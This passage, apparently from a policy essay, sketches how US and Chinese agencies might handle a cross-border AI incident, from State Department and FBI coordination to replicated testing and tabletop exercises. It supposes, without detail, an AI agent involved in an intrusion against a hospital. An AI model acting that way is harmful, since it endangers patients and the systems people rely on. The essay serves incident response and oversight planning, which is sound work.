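The message would then arrive in Washington, where the State Department's watch officers could acknowledge it at once. CISA would warn the hospital. The hospital might already have reported the intrusion to the FBI, which may have opened a case against an unknown Chinese hacker. The State Department would need to reach the FBI's investigators before anyone announced the case.

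Technical follow-up would work better if the laboratory had already published the model, because the US center could then repeat the task itself. Otherwise, the center would depend on a test by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory or CAICT. Both sides could make the result more credible by agreeing on the test beforehand and exchanging the full results, including the attempts in which the agent behaved well.

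The Chinese closing report would probably contain less than the American one, because the Chinese authorities would decide how much the laboratory could admit and the laboratory would worry about revealing where it rented its chips.

Officials could rehearse both versions now, using invented logs and a blank form. The LessWrong post recommends such walkthroughs to find where a system would miss an incident. NIST's planned tabletop exercises could include the American half, and CnAISDA could bring together the Chinese institutions for the other half. Each government would first have to give the players a phone number to call.
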